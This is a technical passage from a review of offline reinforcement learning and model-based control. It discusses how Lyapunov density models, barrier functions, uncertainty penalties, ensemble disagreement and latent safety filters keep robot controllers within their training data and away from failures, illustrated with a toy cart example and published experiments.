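A density limit of c = 0.2 allows both actions at A. If the controller picks action 1, the system goes to B and stays there forever, repeating an action whose probability is only 0.01.

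Of the recorded steps, 45% lead to B and only 1% start there. This can happen if recordings usually end at B, for example because operators stop recording when a robot falls over.

### The Lyapunov density model

Kang and colleagues' solution is a function G(s, a) called a *Lyapunov density model*, or LDM. It uses the same scale as −log P(s, a), on which a higher number means a less familiar pair. A continuous function G is an LDM if it meets two conditions for every state s and action a, where s' is the next state:

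- G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a)
- some next action a' satisfies G(s', a') ≤ G(s, a)

The first condition prevents G from rating a pair as more familiar than it is. The second ensures the controller can always continue without G increasing.

The controller accepts an action only if G(s, a) ≤ −log c. Whenever an action passes this test, the second condition guarantees that an action at the next step will pass too. The first condition guarantees that every state-action pair that passes has a density of at least c. So a controller that starts with an accepted action can stay in distribution for as long as it runs by checking only one step at a time. The same G works for every value of c.

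A function that gave every pair the same enormous value would meet both conditions, but it would reject everything. Kang and colleagues therefore look for the LDM that restricts the controller least. For each pair, it gives the value of −log P at the least familiar point the controller will have to pass through, assuming that it chooses its later actions to keep that value as low as possible. One can calculate it by starting with G = −log P and repeatedly applying the update

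G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min over a' of G(s', a') }

Each round accounts for one more future step. The calculation is the same as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability without a disturbance, except that the sign is changed and log density replaces the distance to the nearest failure.

For the three-state system, one round is enough, because B and C lead only to themselves. The limit is −log 0.2 = 1.61.

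| Action at A | −log P | Lowest G at the next state | G | Density limit | LDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.61 | 4.61 | Accept | Reject |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.39 | Accept | Accept |

A correct LDM would also solve both of the cart's problems. It would reject the useless push of 3, so the planner would use gentle pushes and reach its target at 3. It would also reject any push that took the cart beyond 3, so the cart would never reach the slick track, where the physical filter accepted a push into the wall. But the cart could never go to a target at 4, even though a careful controller could get it there safely.

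How much freedom an LDM leaves a controller depends on how the data was collected. Kang and colleagues computed LDMs for a simple system that spirals away from its centre unless a controller pushes it back. When the data came from random, mostly weak pushes, the LDM-constrained controller could stay at high density only in a very small region near the centre. When the data came from a noisy controller that stabilised the system, the LDM-constrained controller could stay in most of the dense region, because the data included examples of how to remain there.

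### Why looking further ahead may not help

A planner could apply the density limit to every step of its plan instead of just the first. Kang and colleagues construct an example in which this also fails, even though the planner has the true dynamics and density.

In their example, a player starts at 0 on a number line and moves by adding its action to its position. The reward at each step equals the action, so moving right earns a positive reward. The planner looks H steps ahead. Half the data show a player moving left one unit at a time to −H and staying there. The other half show a player moving right to H, taking one of K different actions at random, and stopping.

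With H = 10 and K = 100, each recorded pair along either route has a probability of 1/22, or about 0.045, while each action at position 10 has a probability of only 0.00045. From 0, the planner moves right because a plan of ten steps to the right contains only recorded pairs. The low-probability actions come at step eleven. From 1 onwards, the recordings contain only moves to the right, so the planner can't turn back without leaving the data. An LDM rejects the first move to the right because it takes the whole future into account.

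A longer horizon would solve this case, but for any horizon someone can construct another case where it fails. Longer plans also take more computation and accumulate more model error.

The example shows that the planner leaves the data, but it doesn't show that leaving is harmful. The planner has a perfect model of the dynamics, and moving right would earn a reward of 1 at every step. With the LDM, it instead moves left, losing 1 per step until it reaches −10. An LDM doesn't distinguish harmful departures from the data from harmless ones, so it keeps the planner from earning the reward even when the model is right.

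### Learning the function from recordings

In practice, Kang and colleagues had to learn G from the recordings. After fitting their flow model of the density, they trained one neural network to represent G and another to choose actions with a low G. In the update, they used each recorded next state in place of f(s, a).

The update takes a minimum over next actions, so it tends to select actions for which the network underestimates G. With Q-functions, the problem is overestimation. To counter the underestimation, Kang and colleagues added a training term that raises G for actions outside the data. They adapted the idea from *conservative Q-learning*, a method for learning from fixed data.

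The LDM itself can suffer from distribution shift, a harder problem that Kang acknowledges. To reject a push of 1 from 2.5, the cart's LDM needs a high value at 3.5. No recorded push starts there, so training never corrects G at that position. If the network extrapolated its values from the first three metres, it would accept the push, as a density limit does. The LDM's advantage over a density limit matters most for irrecoverable states, but these are by definition states with little data about what follows, so the LDM has the least to learn from there.

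### Hopper, lunar lander and blood sugar

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a fixed dataset. For each task, they trained a dynamics model on that task's dataset and used it for MPC.

| Task | Goal | Recorded transitions | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Hop to a chosen position | 8.5 million | Trained experts with random noise added to their actions |
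| Lunar lander | Land on a chosen pad | 1.65 million | A trained expert with random noise added to its actions |
| Simulated glucose | Keep a patient's blood sugar near a target | 1 million | A standard feedback controller giving insulin |

They compared four conditions: an LDM limit, a density limit, a limit on disagreement within an ensemble of five dynamics models, and no limit. They ran each condition with five random seeds. If none of the planner's sampled actions met the limit, the controller used a backup policy trained to satisfy it as well as possible.

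Without a limit, the controller rarely succeeded. It did better with the density and ensemble limits, and it got the highest reward with the LDM in all three tasks. Kang and colleagues published these results as charts, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

The threshold had a large effect. In the hopper task, the loosest setting let the robot fall over, as it did with no limit. A middle setting let it hop to its target. At the strictest setting, it stood still, so it stayed in distribution and out of danger but didn't do the task. The comparison used the best threshold for each method, chosen from the results. Kang and colleagues also added up each method's rewards over a range of thresholds to check how sensitive the method was to this choice. An engineer with a real robot would have to choose a threshold in advance or risk some falls while looking for one.

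The experiments may also have favoured the LDM by using a planner that looked only one step ahead. Kang and colleagues say that methods of this kind typically use horizons as low as 10 or 20 steps. A density limit does worst with such a short horizon, because nothing else in the system looks further ahead. A comparison using longer plans would show how much of the LDM's advantage remains.

Kang and colleagues counted physical failures as a proxy for leaving the distribution. Before training the LDM for the hopper and the lander, they manually assigned a low density to the points where a run ended early. This is a sensible repair for states where recordings stop, but it also gives the LDM information about where failures occur. They describe this step only for the LDM, and the density limit apparently used the flow model's own values. Some of the reduction in falls may therefore come from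 the labels instead of the LDM's ability to look ahead. They don't describe any such labels for the glucose task, where the LDM also performed best, so the labels probably don't explain the whole result.

### What remains of the guarantee when the function is wrong

Kang and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a learned LDM: its average error is at most the sum of two terms. The first grows with the fitting error in each round of training, the effective horizon, and *recoverability*, which is the largest factor by which the system can raise its density from any recorded starting point. The second shrinks as the number of rounds increases.

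The controller can still keep the density above a floor, but this floor is lower than c. It falls further if the LDM fits poorly or the density model is inaccurate, and these errors matter more when c is small. If training discounts the future, the floor also falls over time. With the discount factor of 0.9 used for the glucose task, a floor of 0.2 drops to about 0.01 after ten steps, even if every fit is perfect. The other two tasks used no discounting. In that case, the guarantee requires the difference between G and −log P to become negligible after a limited number of steps.

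The proof assumes that the density model's error in log P stays within a fixed bound for every state and action. A version in the appendix allows larger errors for a small fraction of states and actions. Neither assumption is easy to check, because engineers can't use recorded data to measure density errors for states and actions missing from that data.

### Density is only a stand-in for accuracy

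Even a perfect density model can give a high density to a state-action pair unlike almost anything in the recordings. The hopper's state and action together consist of 15 numbers. If each independently followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density would be highest where all 15 are 0, about 1,800 times higher than at a typical recorded pair. Yet only about one pair in four million would lie within a distance of 1 from that point, because all 15 numbers would rarely be close to average at once. Le Lan and Dinh's result about coordinates adds to the problem.

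High density at such a point may do little harm if the model can predict accurately there from the surrounding data. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* reports that Q-functions are fairly accurate inside the *convex hull* of the training data, which contains every weighted average of recorded points. It argues that many offline methods are therefore too conservative, and proposes letting a policy use unfamiliar actions where the Q-function is likely to generalise. That accuracy depends on the true function being reasonably smooth. If the cart's recordings covered both ends of the track but skipped an icy patch in the middle, the patch would be inside the hull, but the model could still be badly wrong there.

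A high density also doesn't make the model accurate. In Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's experiments, some dynamics models made large errors on their own training data, so limiting unfamiliar inputs could not have fixed those errors. And if someone greases the track, the LDM will still accept gentle pushes, because it describes the ungreased track.

Keeping a controller within its training data can also prevent it from doing new tasks. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the experts' training had covered the target positions, so the controller could reach them with familiar behaviour. A task that required new states would have forced it to break the limit or fail. A controller that always stays within its data never collects the recordings that would let engineers relax the limit.

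### In-distribution barrier functions

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) adapts control barrier functions to the same purpose. It uses the same kind of safety filter, with a function B that is positive in familiar states and negative elsewhere. The system works directly from camera images.

The training data contain only safe demonstrations, so the program has to generate its own examples of unfamiliar states. It first trains a behaviour-cloning model on the demonstrations. From each recorded state, it samples random actions and keeps those to which the cloning model assigns low probability. It then uses a learned dynamics model to predict the state each action leads to after one step, and trains B to be negative at that state. This keeps the examples close to the edge of the data, but the labels can be wrong because an unusual action sometimes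 leads to an ordinary state.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated tasks with deliberately unsafe controllers. In one, a round robot headed straight for its goal in a room with an obstacle in the middle. In the other, a car drove straight ahead at a constant speed in a corridor with four right-angled turns. The table gives the percentage of time spent in collision. For the robot, this also includes time with its centre outside the room.

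| Filter | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 81.0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Limit on action density, strictest of three settings | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Limit on ensemble disagreement, best of three settings | 42.9 | 78.6 |

The barrier function also changed commands less than the strict density limit did. On a measure based on the squared change to each command, the barrier function scored 109 for the robot, compared with 189 for the density limit. For the car, the figures were 278 and 751.

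These are large improvements, especially as the density limit had the true state and the barrier function had only images. But the two alternatives were at a disadvantage because they let the careless command through unchanged if none of 200 sampled actions met their limit. Kang and colleagues' controllers switched to a backup policy in that situation, and a similar rule here might have prevented some of the collisions.

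Castañeda and colleagues also used collisions as a proxy for leaving the distribution. The proxy is built into their data because they excluded every run that hit something or, in the driving task, was bound to crash. Staying near the data therefore also meant staying away from the walls. This is a practical way to enforce both constraints with one filter, but it works only if the person choosing the demonstrations can recognise irrecoverable states. Castañeda and colleagues state that the filter has no guarantee, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of points.

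### Constraining the policy during training

Offline reinforcement learning usually applies the constraint during training instead of filtering the policy's actions later. A *policy constraint* keeps the new policy close to the *behaviour policy*, which is whatever produced the recorded actions. Training then selects for actions with high Q-values among those the behaviour policy could plausibly have taken. Other methods do not constrain the policy directly, but lower the Q-values of actions unlike those in the data.

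A policy constraint depends on how common an action is in a given state, regardless of how common the state itself is. In the three-state example, action 1 accounts for 64% of the recorded actions at A, so a policy constraint would favour it over action 2. At B, the only action accounts for 100% of the recorded actions, so the constraint would not penalise it, even though B is almost absent from the data. A density limit would reject the action at B, but too late to help.

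Some methods therefore consider where an action leads. In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Jiang and Tan train a policy to prefer actions whose outcomes have a higher data density, so that it stays in distribution or returns to it. An LDM gives little help with returning to the distribution. Suppose the system is in a state where every action has a probability of 0.01. One action keeps the system there forever, and another leads straight back to familiar states. Both have a G of 4.61, because G depends only on the least familiar point on the path.

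The latent space of a flow model can also be used to constrain a policy. Given a state, the flow turns a latent vector z, drawn from a normal distribution, into an action. Vectors near the centre of the distribution produce actions that are common in the training data. A policy can then choose z instead of the action. *Let Offline RL Flow* (2022) points out that a policy trained to maximise Q-values may pick extreme values of z, which produce unfamiliar actions. It proposes training the flow with a bounded latent space so that the policy can't pick such values.

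*Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL* (ICML 2026) limits how far the policy's distribution over z can move from the flow's original one. Because the flow is reversible, this also limits how far the distribution over actions can move. Total variation distance, for example, is the same before and after a reversible mapping. The paper also derives a limit on Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the actions are. These limits apply to distance from the distribution the flow learned, so how well they limit distance from the real data depends on how well the flow fits that data.

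They also apply to the choice of action in each state, so on their own they wouldn't exclude action 1 at A. For physical safety, the method uses a separate signal, derived from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, that gives more weight to actions that keep the system safe. The paper reports competitive rewards and low rates of safety violations on several benchmarks.

A separate physical safety function learned offline can have the same weakness as a Q-function. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) explains that learning a reachability function from fixed data may require evaluating actions outside the data, which can lead to severe underestimates of danger. The safety function therefore needs protection from unfamiliar inputs too.

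Existing methods struggle to combine safety and reward with staying close to the data, according to *Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching for Safe and Performant Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal and Tayal, 2026). *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization* describes a test on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. A "guardian" that limits how often a patient's predicted course leaves a trusted region reduced the shift in patient states. The reported improvement in compliance with medical safety limits came from combining the guardian with explicit limits on the patient's state. This fits the view that the two constraints need to be specified separately, although a test on past records can't show how patients would have responded to the recommended treatment.

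### A fusion controller trained to avoid its simulator's weak spots

Engineers can sometimes identify where a model is unreliable without estimating a density. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma for fusion research. The network learned entirely in a simulator based on physical equations, then controlled the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak in Switzerland without further training.

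Degrave and colleagues' simulator was generally accurate, but they knew it represented some conditions poorly. They trained the policy to avoid these conditions, a technique they call *learned-region avoidance*. Some reward terms discouraged the policy from approaching them, and in other cases the program stopped the simulation and gave a large negative reward. They used the same stopping rules to enforce operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, so one mechanism dealt with both model error and physical safety.

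Degrave and colleagues also used the technique to address a fault in the real power supplies. When the current in a coil changed direction and the controller requested too little voltage, the supply could get stuck and deliver no current for some time. They added a penalty for currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage as the current changed direction, so that the current passed quickly through the range near zero.

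The controller produced several complicated plasma shapes on the real machine, including two separate plasmas at once. It succeeded partly because it avoided conditions where the simulator was unreliable, and partly because Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma's properties and simulated sensor noise and delays during training. The policy learned to avoid those conditions through penalties in training, which, unlike a correct LDM, don't guarantee that it always will.

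The method also relied on knowing where the simulator was unreliable, which is harder with a learned dynamics model. The cart's engineers had no reason to expect problems on the track beyond 3 metres. They could only have noticed that they had never recorded a push there.

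## Can a controller tell when its model is wrong?

A density limit rejects unfamiliar actions even when the model predicts their outcomes accurately, and accepts familiar actions even when the model predicts their outcomes badly. A controller that could estimate its model's error would avoid both mistakes. It can look for signs of error by comparing the predictions of several models before it acts, or by comparing a prediction with sensor readings afterwards.

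### Disagreement among several models

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system, such as gusts of wind, and more data won't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so it is the kind that matters for unfamiliar states and actions.

Engineers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a set of neural networks trained separately to model the same system. Each network starts from different random weights and often trains on a different random sample of the recorded data. The networks make similar predictions near the training data, where they were fitted to the same outcomes, but their predictions can differ far from it, where no data constrains them. In a *probabilistic ensemble*, each network predicts an average next state and a spread around it. The spread represents aleatoric uncertainty,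 and the differences between the networks' predictions represent epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose engineers train three networks on the cart's recordings. All three are exact for pushes up to 1. Beyond that, they predict that each extra unit of push moves the cart 0.7, 1 and 1.3 metres respectively. For a push of 3 from the start of the track, they predict positions of 2.4, 3 and 3.6 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.49 metres. This spread is a useful warning because the networks agree on gentle pushes. But the wheels spin and the cart stays at 0, so the average prediction is wrong by 3 metres, about six times the standard deviation.

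The warning would disappear if all three networks continued the same straight line. The networks in an ensemble usually share an architecture, which strongly affects how they extrapolate, so agreement far from the data is weak evidence that they are right.

### Penalties and cut-offs

Two methods from 2020 made uncertainty estimates a standard part of offline learning with a dynamics model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

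r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The policy then trains inside the learned model on the reduced reward.

The proof compares a policy's total reward in the model with its true total reward. The difference is a discounted sum of one-step errors along the imagined path, each measured by how much the wrong next state changes the policy's true value. If the penalty λu is at least as large as this error at every step, the penalised total can't exceed the true total. Training then maximises a lower bound on the true reward, so a policy can't get a high penalised score from the model's errors alone.

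The proof requires a large λ. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99, so an error estimate u of 0.01 cancels almost all of the largest possible reward for a step. The proof also requires that u never understate the error. Yu and colleagues assume this in the proof, but in practice they estimate the error with a rule of thumb.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original MOPO experiments chose the penalty weight λ from only two values, 1 and 5. Sources also describe the uncertainty estimate u differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as typically the disagreement within an ensemble. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), MOPO originally used the largest spread that any single network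 predicted, which measures aleatoric uncertainty. The 2021 paper found that penalties based on the whole ensemble correlated best with the model's true error.

In the cart example, the result depends heavily on λ. The table uses the average of the three networks' predictions, with the standard deviation of those predictions as u. The target is again at 3.

| Pushes | Predicted total reward | Penalised, λ = 5 | Penalised, λ = 10 | True total reward |
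|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 0 | −2.4 | −4.9 | −9 |
| 2, 1, 0 | −1 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −7 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

With λ = 5, the planner switches from a push of 3 to a push of 2, and the wheels still spin. With λ = 10, it chooses the gentle pushes and reaches the target.

The other method, MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, ends an imagined rollout as soon as the uncertainty passes a fixed cut-off, which discourages the policy from leaving the known region. Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty has the advantage of letting the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. A cut-off also needs careful tuning. If the cart's engineers set it at a standard deviation of 0.1, it would allow pushes of up to 1.4, even though the wheels spin at anything above 1.

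### Using a model only where it is certain

Developers often limit exploitation by keeping imagined rollouts short, as Janner and colleagues did. The position paper *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) argues that short rollouts can make a controller short-sighted. It proposes restricting where the controller uses the model instead of how far ahead it looks. Its *certain area* contains the state-action pairs whose epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold, and a rollout ends when it leaves this area. The certain area resembles the in-distribution set D_c, but it is defined by ensemble disagreement instead of density.

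Small errors can still add up where the model is certain. A common way to run an ensemble is to pick one network at random for each step, which makes the imagined system look more random than the real one. Frauenknecht and colleagues' method, Infoprop, treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of the same true outcome. It combines them, giving more weight to networks that predict a smaller spread, and estimates how much information about the real system is lost at each step. It ends the rollout when the total loss passes a second threshold.

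They report that a small, unstable one-wheeled robot learned to race this way after 11 minutes of driving and outperformed a nonlinear MPC controller. The group's Dyna-SAuR method learns a safety filter that avoids both failures and uncertain regions. It reduced failures a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures, though it offers no strict guarantee. As the robot collects data, the uncertain regions shrink and the filter becomes less restrictive.

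These results are good, but they assume that each network can represent the true dynamics well enough, which wasn't always the case in Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's experiments. Frauenknecht and colleagues also limit their claims to models that predict measured quantities such as joint angles, and they describe uncertainty in latent models as underexplored.

### Do offline controllers need pessimism?

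MOPO and MOReL are pessimistic because they count uncertainty against an action. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) questions whether this pessimism is always necessary. It starts with a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. Option A pays out half the time. The recordings contain only A, so an ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for B as for A.

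With a large enough penalty, a controller always chooses A, even if B is better. Ni and colleagues' controller has no penalty. It trains on all the ensemble's predictions about B and remembers the results of its earlier choices, so it learns to try B briefly and then keep whichever option gives more reward. Over 100 choices, it does slightly worse than the pessimistic controller if B is worse than A, and much better if B is better.

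Their full algorithm, NEUBAY, matched leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets of simulated control tasks and set records on seven. It often uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Long rollouts accumulate model error, but they also reduce the effect of an inflated value function, because the training target multiplies the estimated value of the rollout's last state by γ^H, where H is the number of steps. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200.

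NEUBAY still depends on detecting uncertainty, because it stops rollouts where ensemble disagreement is high. Unlike MOReL, it doesn't penalise the policy for stopping, and instead credits it with the estimated value of the state it reached. The results are therefore evidence against penalising uncertainty, but not against measuring it. NEUBAY did best on low-quality datasets and on medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, so pessimism may be the better choice for data from a skilled operator.

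The benchmarks measure reward, but trying an unknown action has different consequences when it can break something. A cart with this kind of policy could try a push of 3 from the start of the track, detect that it hadn't moved, and switch to gentle pushes. But at position 3.5, trying a push of 1 would send it into the wall.

### Safety filters inside a world model

Classical safety filters need equations for the system and a written definition of failure. Few engineers could write either for a robot that has to avoid spilling a drink. In 2025, Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy introduced *latent safety filters*, which learn a model of the system and what counts as failure from camera recordings with failures labeled.

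The developers first train a world model and a classifier ℓ(z), which is negative when the latent state z shows a failure. They then use reinforcement learning inside the world model to fit a safety value V(z), which is negative when the robot will fail whatever it does. The calculation is the same as for Tayal and colleagues' barrier, but it uses the world model's predictions instead of recorded next states. In practice, training also adds a discount factor. While the robot is working, the filter predicts the state that each proposed action would lead to. If V for that state is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise a fallback policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest V.

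Errors in the world model can carry over to the filter. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a certain obstacle. When the car drove into the obstacle in the model's predictions, the next predicted images showed it somewhere safe. A filter trained on such predictions would learn that driving into the obstacle is harmless.

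Their remedy, UNISafe, counts highly uncertain predictions as failures. It replaces the classifier's output with

min{ ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) }

where u is the ensemble's disagreement, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. The result is negative if the robot fails or if u exceeds ε. Because V looks ahead, the filter also avoids states from which the robot would later have to choose between a known failure and an unpredictable action. The drone that could only escape the tree with an unrecorded manoeuvre was in such a state. A Lyapunov density model looks ahead in a similar way but leaves out physical failures.

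Seo and colleagues train five or ten small networks, separately from the world model, to predict the next latent state. They measure the networks' disagreement with the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which is the uncertainty of the combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. For example, if two networks predict positions 0.2 metres apart, the divergence is 0.38 when each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, but only 0.005 when each has a standard deviation of 1 metre, because 0.2 metres is small compared with that spread.

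To set ε, they use recordings held back from training. For each recorded run, they find the level of disagreement that is exceeded in only a small, chosen fraction of steps. They then set ε high enough to cover this level for most of the runs. With 99 runs and a 5% tolerance, ε would be the 95th lowest of the 99 levels. A new run from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of staying within ε on all but the chosen fraction of its steps. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many bad predictions the filter misses.

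On a simulated car whose recordings contained no failures, the calibrated filter classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Raising ε by 0.3 cut this to 0.71, and lowering it by 0.3 cut it to 0.90. A filter based on the density of the latent state and action scored 0.92.

A harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results as percentages over 1,000 starting positions.

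| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| Latent safety filter, no uncertainty | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| UNISafe with density instead of disagreement | 66 | 24 | 10 |
| UNISafe with plain variance across the ensemble | 54 | 18 | 28 |
| UNISafe with Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72 | 20 | 8 |

With UNISafe, the robot failed half as often as it did without a filter, but it still failed in one attempt in five. Using plain variance, which doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, led to slightly fewer failures but many more unfinished attempts. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded Jenga runs on a real robot arm. The tower had collapsed in all 50, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than a filter that didn't use uncertainty.

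Castañeda and colleagues' limit on ensemble disagreement did much worse, perhaps because it checked one action at a time and had no fallback.

### When disagreement stays low

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs, then added a slippery patch that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement barely changed when the car entered the patch, and it stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car crashed. A map of disagreement over many positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the patch and the rest of the area.

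This case is like greasing the part of the cart's track that the recordings cover. The networks had all learned from the same dry surface, so they all made the same wrong prediction. An ensemble estimates the uncertainty that remains after training on the recordings, and these recordings left little uncertainty about how fast the car would move. They were out of date, so training more networks on them would not have helped.

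Another filter in the test, ACoFi, becomes more cautious when its safety value differs from the target used to train it. Its warning signal also stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. The safety value and the target came from the same wrong model, so they could match while being wrong about the car.

Latent models can also understate uncertainty when the world hasn't changed. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent state-space model, the kind of latent model used in the Dreamer programs. They trained it on four simulated tasks, five times each, with an ensemble of five networks to measure disagreement. They had the model predict 50 steps from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, then carried out the same actions in the simulator.

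The error in the body's predicted position grew whether rollouts began from familiar or unfamiliar states. The networks' disagreement stayed low from familiar states, while from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same low level. Berger and colleagues suggest that imagined rollouts drift towards latent states that are common in the training data, where the networks agree, even though the real robot is in a different state. They compared this with an ensemble that predicts measured quantities for a similar running robot. From an unfamiliar state, that ensemble's predictions became unstable and its disagreement was high.

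The model also predicted too much reward. The latent states well covered by the training data seem to be those of a robot performing well, so when the model simulates a robot in trouble, its predictions tend to drift back toward a successful run. An uncertainty penalty like MOPO's would then shrink as the predictions got worse.

Berger and colleagues' evidence is stronger for familiar states than for unfamiliar ones. They chose the unfamiliar states with the highest disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so disagreement would probably have fallen somewhat even without drift. That objection doesn't apply to the familiar states, where error grew and disagreement didn't. They inferred the drift from two-dimensional pictures of the latent space and present it as an observation, not a firm finding. They suspect that the model's design causes it, in which case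 a better uncertainty estimate would not be enough to fix it. Hansen and Wang's warning signs also come from inside a world model, but they closely followed the quality of its predictions, so the problem may not affect every latent model.

UNISafe partly protects against this drift. Its safety value is set by the worst moment of an imagined run, so one early step with disagreement above the threshold counts as a failure even if disagreement falls afterwards. A run would still pass if its error built up in small steps, each below the threshold.

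### Comparing predictions with what happens

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the model's error directly. At each step, the world model predicts the next latent state. After the robot acts, the encoder produces a latent state from the new camera images, and the distance between the two states is the observed error. On the slippery patch, this error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

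The filter calculates a radius from the model's recent errors. It looks for the lowest safety value among all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses that value to decide whether to allow the action. If the model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes.

A method called *adaptive conformal inference* sets the radius at a level that a certain percentage of past errors fall below. In Cao and Bansal's experiments, the target is for the error to exceed the radius on 20% of steps, so the percentage starts at 80%. It rises by 4 points each time a new error exceeds the radius and falls by 1 point each time one doesn't, so the changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. A fixed maximum, set from separate recordings, keeps the radius from growing until it covers latent states that make no physical sense. The filter uses this maximum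 at first, while it has few past errors to learn from.

Suppose the cart has such a filter, with the latest error as its radius. At 3.2, on the slick track, a push of 0.4 should take the cart to 3.6 but takes it to 4, so the error is 0.4. If the planner then proposes a push of 0.7 from 4, the filter predicts 4.7, adds 0.4 and rejects the push because 5.1 is past the wall, which prevents a crash. But it would accept a push of 0.55, since 4.55 plus 0.4 is 4.95, even though the cart would actually slide to 5.1 and crash. Larger pushes produce larger errors on this track, so past errors don't bound the next one. If the first push on the slick track had been 1, starting from 3.2, the cart would have hit the wall before the filter had measured any error.

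Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a similar success rate to the others. They then created errors by changing the time step the world model assumed or giving it old camera images. With these errors, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished. The arm stalled because it kept entering states that UNISafe classed as uncertain, which triggered the fallback policy. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate, though it also left more attempts unfinished than under normal conditions.

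Disagreement was therefore too low to keep the car safe, but high enough to make the arm stall. Cao and Bansal suggest that disagreement is more likely in the arm's task because it involves richer images and many kinds of contact.

### 480 runs with a tomato

In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. A good filter would prevent the failures without spoiling the successes.

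| Condition | Recorded failures prevented |
|---|---|
| Same kind of runs as in the training data | All four filters prevented many |
| A sudden jerk throws the tomato out of the pan | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe prevented many; the other two prevented few |
| The world model receives images ten steps old | Cao and Bansal's filter prevented the most; the next best prevented half as many |

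The ensemble probably treated old images as normal because each one resembled the training data. But the images no longer matched the arm's movements, which increased the observed error.

The replays make the comparison fair because every filter received the same proposed actions. But a recording can't respond when a filter intervenes, so the test doesn't show how well a robot would then finish its task. It also couldn't reproduce the stalling that UNISafe caused in simulation. With only 20 replays per condition, small differences between filters are weak evidence that one is better than another.

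Searching for the worst latent state slows the filter. Each step took about 40 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. This was fast enough for the arm, which ran at 15 steps per second and so allowed 67 milliseconds per step, but it would have been too slow at 30 steps per second.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, but the limit is loose with their hardware settings. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 62% of steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. With the settings for the simulated arm, the limit is 47% of steps, and it holds with a probability of 95%. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to change the robot's behaviour. Even a tight limit would apply to errors in latent space, not collisions, and Cao and Bansal state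 that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

### What each signal can detect

| Signal | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density in the training data | Unfamiliar states and actions, before the robot acts | Wrong predictions for familiar ones, as on a greased track | A density model, which is hard to fit in many dimensions; rejects unfamiliar actions that would have been fine |
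| Ensemble disagreement | Predictions that the data leave undecided, before the robot acts | Errors that all the networks share; rollouts that drift back to familiar latent states | Several extra networks; can stall the robot |
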